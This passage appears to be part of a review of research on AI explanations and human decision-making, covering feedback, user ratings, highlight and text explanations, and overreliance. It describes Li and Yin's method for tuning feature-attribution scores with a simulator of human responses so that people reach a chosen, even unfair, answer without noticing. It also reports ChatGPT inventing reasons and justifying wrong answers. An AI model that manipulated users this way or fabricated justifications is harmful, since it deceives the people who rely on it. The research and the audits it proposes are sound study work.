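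Feedback may teach people more. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those told the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who were not told. Only the group with feedback improved during the experiment, and its odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair. People without feedback did worst when they felt most certain.

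The 65.1% is close to the result for trained hints, even though these participants had no hints. But comparing two passages is easier than judging one, so the figures do not show that feedback works as well as trained hints. Feedback also does not always work. When Jakesch and colleagues gave people feedback on individual profiles, accuracy stayed at 51.2%.

In principle, developers could reward a system for how much people learn instead of for whether their next answer is right. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used records of past decisions to train systems that adapt the help they give. Systems trained for accuracy consistently raised accuracy, but training for learning worked only in certain cases. Harvard's engineering school describes two experiments from this work,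 in which 316 and 964 people made decisions about patients. In both, the system trained for accuracy did better than one that always gave a recommendation and an explanation.

### Steering people towards a chosen answer

The researchers chose to set y in the reward formula to the right answer. Someone else could set it to the answer they wanted people to give, and use the same simulator and training to write misleading hints.

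Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied feature-highlighting explanations. Their participants predicted people's incomes, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or judged whether a text was biased or toxic. Each case came with an AI's prediction and a score for how much each feature or word had contributed to that prediction. Li and Yin trained a small neural network on the decisions of 272 people to predict how someone would respond to a given case, prediction and set of scores. The network was right 65–79% of the time, depending on the task.

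They then started from random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the response they wanted. The only restriction was that the scores had to add up in favour of the AI's actual prediction. The finished explanation therefore contained no information about how the AI had reached its prediction, though it looked like an ordinary chart of LIME or SHAP scores.

One experiment used altered explanations to try to make people's decisions unfair. For example, the explanations pushed people to predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women, or to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Everyone saw the same AI predictions. People who saw the altered LIME or SHAP scores made significantly less fair decisions about income, reoffending and biased text than people who saw the genuine scores. The effect on toxic text was only marginally significant.

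In another experiment, Li and Yin used the method to help people. The right answer would not be available in real use, so they steered people toward the answer from a statistical method that combines the AI's prediction with people's independent judgements. The altered scores significantly raised accuracy on three of the four tasks. The exception was toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

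In both experiments, people did not notice the alterations and rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as genuine ones, whether the alterations helped or harmed their decisions. The helpful version improved accuracy even though it was not faithful. Asking users whether an explanation seems reasonable would not have exposed the harmful version.

Written hints protect readers a little more, since people can check whether a quoted phrase is in the post. But both hints about "pumped but pretty nervous too" would pass that check, so an attacker could mislead people using only true statements.

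The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Jakesch and colleagues trained models to predict which profiles people would take for human-written, and the models were right only about 58% of the time. The researchers then used such models to select AI-written profiles that were likely to pass as human-written. People judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles humans had written.

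Li and Yin conclude that records of how people respond to AI need protection, because anyone who has them can build a simulator. Shu and colleagues have released both their record of human decisions and their trained model, which lets other researchers check the results but also makes the record and model available for misuse. Auditors could look for manipulation by running a system on cases with known answers and counting, for each group of people the decisions affect, how often its explanations support the wrong answer.

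## Ratings, interviews and studies of how people read explanations

Li and Yin's participants rated manipulated explanations about as useful as genuine ones, so a good rating does not prove that an explanation improves judgement. Ratings and interviews can still show which explanations people want, how they use them and what they misunderstand.

### Written explanations built on people's own habits

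Naveed and colleagues began by interviewing ten university graduates about how they spot fake product reviews. The interviewees tended to trust short reviews in everyday words and reviews that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses. They were suspicious of long, elaborate reviews and of contradictions, digressions, studio-quality photographs and repeated urging to buy.

Some of these habits may be unreliable. In the guidelines from Lai and colleagues' hotel study, a lack of concrete detail was a sign of a fake, while these interviewees worried about too much detail. Both could be right, since hotels and products differ. But the interviewees admitted that their rules had sometimes failed. One had believed a fake review because it was in plain, repetitive English that they thought nobody would pay for.

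The researchers put these habits into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified reviews and gave reasons of the kind the interviewees had mentioned. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language" based on those reasons. In one fake review, the writer described buying the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. According to the explanation, this was a contradiction that made the story unbelievable. ChatGPT had correctly classified the review as fake, but the purchases weren't contradictory, since a parent could easily buy the same product for two children.

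Next, 166 online participants looked at six reviews, each shown with a written explanation and with coloured highlighting from a separate classifier. They compared the two formats on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Decision support | 1.20 |
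| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Lower mental effort | 0.83 |

People strongly preferred writing, but the six ratings are not separate findings. Satisfaction correlated with understandability at 0.99, and trust with decision support at 0.96. People probably formed one overall opinion and repeated it in most of their answers, and only the mental effort rating was fairly distinct.

The comments help explain why people preferred the written explanations. Participants called them clear, logical and human-like, and many found the highlighting arbitrary. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant", as the missing-reason account would predict. A few liked the highlighting because it was quick to take in. Some found the written explanations wordy or repetitive, and several wanted a short text combined with a few highlights.

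Naveed and colleagues did not measure whether either format helped people judge reviews more accurately. The "decision support" score records only whether people felt an explanation helped them decide. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so believing its explanations never led anyone to a wrong answer. An explanation that matches people's existing habits could feel just as natural when it supports a wrong verdict.

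### Helpfulness ratings when half the answers are wrong

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, included wrong answers and measured accuracy as well as opinions. They first had 40 people answer questions about short passages and explain their answers by either highlighting the passage or writing text. This produced 156 explanations (74 highlights and 82 texts).

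Of the 82 texts, 60 copied or paraphrased part of the passage. Only six clarified something or ruled out another answer. For example, one question asked for the highest fee for non-boarding pupils at British public schools, and a participant explained that the larger figure in the passage, £27,000, was for boarders. So most people who had to explain in words did much the same as people who highlighted. That may have been enough, since the answers were in the passages.

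Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong. Some saw explanations that people had made, while others saw machine-made ones or none. The researchers told everyone that an AI had produced the answers and explanations. The machine highlights came from two attribution methods, integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. ChatGPT wrote the machine texts, with instructions to explain why the given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

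| Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Questions used for highlights** | |
| None | 79.2% |
| Only the AI's answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| Highlights by people | 71.9% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| **Questions used for texts** | |
| None | 72.5% |
| Sentences taken from the passage | 67.5% |
| Texts by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Texts by people | 76.7% |

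The results in the two halves of the table come from different questions, so they do not show whether highlighting or writing works better. Within each half, the differences in accuracy were not significant. With at least 15 people in each condition, the study could have detected only large effects.

People rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than highlights from integrated gradients, although they were most accurate with integrated gradients. They also trusted the AI more when it gave sentences from the passage than when it gave ChatGPT's texts, but they were equally accurate with both.

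Pafla and colleagues argue that an explanation that seems helpful can lower accuracy when it supports a wrong answer. They found that people who trusted the AI more were less accurate (correlation −0.38), as were people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). However, the AI was wrong half the time, so anyone who trusted it completely would have scored 50%. With a more accurate AI, the same trust might have raised accuracy.

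It is also unclear whether low trust helped participants notice mistakes or noticing mistakes lowered their trust. Participants rated their trust after judging all eight answers, so those who had noticed mistakes had good reason to give a low rating. The results for relevance propagation don't fit the researchers' argument well either. Participants found those highlights significantly less helpful than human ones, but their accuracy was almost the same with both. The harm the researchers describe is plausible, and the chest X-ray experiment provides stronger evidence for it, but this study did not demonstrate it.

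Whether the AI was right affected the ratings more than the kind of explanation did, with people rating explanations of right answers as better and more helpful. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people may like a highlight when it marks the words they would have chosen themselves, which they call *explanation confirmation bias*. They noticed this in themselves when checking the machine highlights before the study. If this is right, a high rating may partly mean that the reader already agreed with the AI.

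### How people use highlights while deciding

In the lab study by Qu and colleagues, 30 people judged whether medical articles belonged to the topics an AI had assigned. Each person judged 12 articles with only the AI's topic shown, and 12 with highlighted sentences and a confidence value added. Half the topics were wrong. The table shows how the highlights and confidence value affected accuracy and people's ratings out of 7. The error recovery figures come from applying the accuracy formula to the published averages.

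| | Topic only | With highlights and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Right when the AI is right | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Error recovery | 52% | 55% |
| Rated confidence | 3.70 | 5.17 |
| Rated understanding of the AI's predictions | 3.28 | 5.33 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in confidence and understanding were clearly significant. People felt much surer of decisions that were little or no better. They also spent about 15 seconds longer on each article with the additions, so they had not simply stopped thinking.

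The interviews give some idea of how participants spent their time. Twenty-three people used the highlights to double-check a decision they had already made, and 25 used them to question the AI's prediction. Sixteen said the highlights affected how they read, for example by leading them to read the highlighted sentences first or to read only those. Some used them to learn about the subject. One noticed that "plasma" kept appearing in highlighted sentences about haematology and began to treat it as a clue.

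A highlighted sentence could expose a mistake or hide it. Some articles mentioned the assigned topic only as a subject for future research, so the topic was wrong, but the AI highlighted the sentence because it contained the right keyword. People who checked the context could see the mistake, while others saw the keyword and a high confidence value and agreed with the AI. This may be one reason the average effect on accuracy was small.

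People also misunderstood the display. Twelve thought a darker highlight meant more keywords, but a single influential word could produce the same colour. Some took 50% confidence to mean the AI was somewhat confident, when it meant the AI was very uncertain. Two ignored the highlights whenever confidence was low, although the highlights could still have pointed to the most relevant part of the article.

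### Reading too much into a clear explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how well people recognise what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people, most with little knowledge of machine learning, four explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of a disease:

- a bar chart of how important each health measurement was to the model overall
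- a graph of how the prediction changed with two of the measurements
- a *counterfactual*, a sentence stating which changes would have led to a low-risk prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

For each one, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart might show that blood glucose mattered most, but it could not show whether a higher body mass index raised or lowered the predicted risk.

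People understood what the simpler displays showed, answering correctly 85% of the time with the graph and 68% with the bar chart, compared with 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what an explanation didn't show. "Cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but people chose it fewer than two times on average. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

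Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people understand easily are also more likely to mislead them. That may be too broad. The counterfactual was the only explanation whose limits people recognised significantly more often than those of the others, and they did so just 39% of the time. The model itself was the hardest to understand, but people did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the graph or bar chart. Each explanation was also tested with its own statements, and some may have been trickier than others.

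All four explanations were about the model rather than what was happening in the patient's body, so the experiment does not compare marking with describing. It is still relevant to the missing-reason account because people drew conclusions that the explanations, though accurate, did not support, much as readers make up a reason why "Chicago" counts against a hotel review. Clarity ratings would probably not reveal such mistakes, since people also rated the graph and the bar chart as the easiest to understand.

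### How long people take and when they change their minds

People cannot benefit from details they do not read. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. It gave either no explanation or a feature-highlighting one, which showed the facts that mattered most through highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

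| Explanation | Time for the final choice, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching to the AI's answer, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

The odds apply to cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first choice, and they are imprecise. The true figure for the text could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 22.

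Switching may have been more common in the later groups because they used a different AI, rather than because of the explanation format. The groups that saw highlights or no explanation took part in a first round, in which the researchers chose the AI's answers in advance and made explanations to fit them. The groups that saw bar charts or text took part later and used a real classifier. These two formats were tested in the same round, but the results are too imprecise to show that one was more convincing than the other.

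Spillner and colleagues measured how long people took to decide, not where they looked. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation together. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, but the case was easy and the AI had agreed with all of them, so they had little reason to read on.

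People's final choices were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20 seconds. Harder cases probably took longer, so this does not show that reading the explanations made decisions worse, but reading time is a poor measure of whether an explanation helped.

People with no experience of AI seemed especially easy to convince. With the text, they switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with experience switched 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, so they followed the AI less often but were somewhat better at telling when they should. The subgroups were small, and the researchers did not test the differences statistically.

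### Invented reasons and stated trust

A fluent explanation can make people say they trust an AI without changing their decisions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them suggestions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations from ChatGPT, which had to justify each suggestion using a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

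When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer only about 8% of the time, both with and without explanations. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without. But the group with explanations gave the AI a median trust score of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for the other group. The trust scores come from only 31 people, and none of these differences were significant, so the study is only weak evidence that people's stated trust can differ from their behaviour.

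It is more informative about whether people notice invented reasons. Participants knew that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the song's tempo. None of the 23 people who commented on the explanations pointed this out, but one noticed that the explanations contradicted one another.

### Why ratings cannot stand in for accuracy

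Buçinca, Lin and colleagues directly tested the use of ratings in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, neither people's opinions nor results from proxy tasks predicted how well people performed when making decisions with an AI.

A *proxy task* is a simpler substitute for the real decision, such as using an explanation to guess what the AI will answer. Someone who sees "Chicago" in red can guess the classifier's verdict on the hotel review without knowing whether the review is deceptive. An explanation can therefore help people do very well on the proxy task without helping them catch any errors.

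Ratings have a similar weakness. People usually rate an explanation without knowing whether it led them to the right answer, so they have to judge it by how clear it seemed, how confident it made them feel and whether they agreed with it. An explanation for a wrong answer can do well on all three.

What people like differs from what helps them in very different tasks. Doctors preferred the text that made them more likely to accept wrong advice about X-rays, and training hints on people's preferences barely helped readers recognise AI-written posts. Spillner and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment on *cognitive forcing*, in which a system is designed to make people think before they accept its advice, for instance by having them make their own choice first. This reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked it less.

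Ratings do sometimes reflect how much an explanation helps, though. In the translation experiment, the error highlights had the lowest rating and also helped the least. Low ratings and complaints can also show that people do not understand an explanation, as when Naveed and colleagues' participants found the coloured words arbitrary. But a high rating is not evidence of better decisions, so a developer who chose between two formats on ratings alone could easily pick the one that leads people to miss more errors.

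### Understanding and accountability as goals

People may want explanations for reasons other than making better decisions. Someone whose review a shop has removed as fake may want to know why, whether or not the explanation makes them better at spotting fake reviews, and may need a reason they can dispute. Xuan and colleagues point to European data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind some automated decisions.

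Naveed and colleagues develop this view into what they call *double accountability*, the idea that an explanation should both help people understand how the AI reached its decision and connect that decision to evidence they can assess. A faithful heat map that nobody understands does poorly on both requirements, and a readable story with little connection to the model fails the first. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether people can work out why the evidence supports a decision and contest the decision when it does not.

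This is a good reason not to judge explanations by accuracy alone, but ratings are not a good substitute. People can feel that they understand an explanation when they don't, as Xuan and colleagues' overconfident participants did. If the goal is understanding, researchers can ask people what does and does not follow from an explanation, and if the goal is accountability, they can test whether people successfully challenge wrong decisions.

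Accountability also makes faithfulness more important. Naveed and colleagues based their written explanations on people's reasoning rather than the AI's. Suppose a shop removes a genuine review and explains that the writer contradicted themselves about who a present was for. The writer could prove that they have a daughter and a son and bought a present for each. But if the AI had flagged the review for something else, such as the writer's grammar, it might well reject their next review too.
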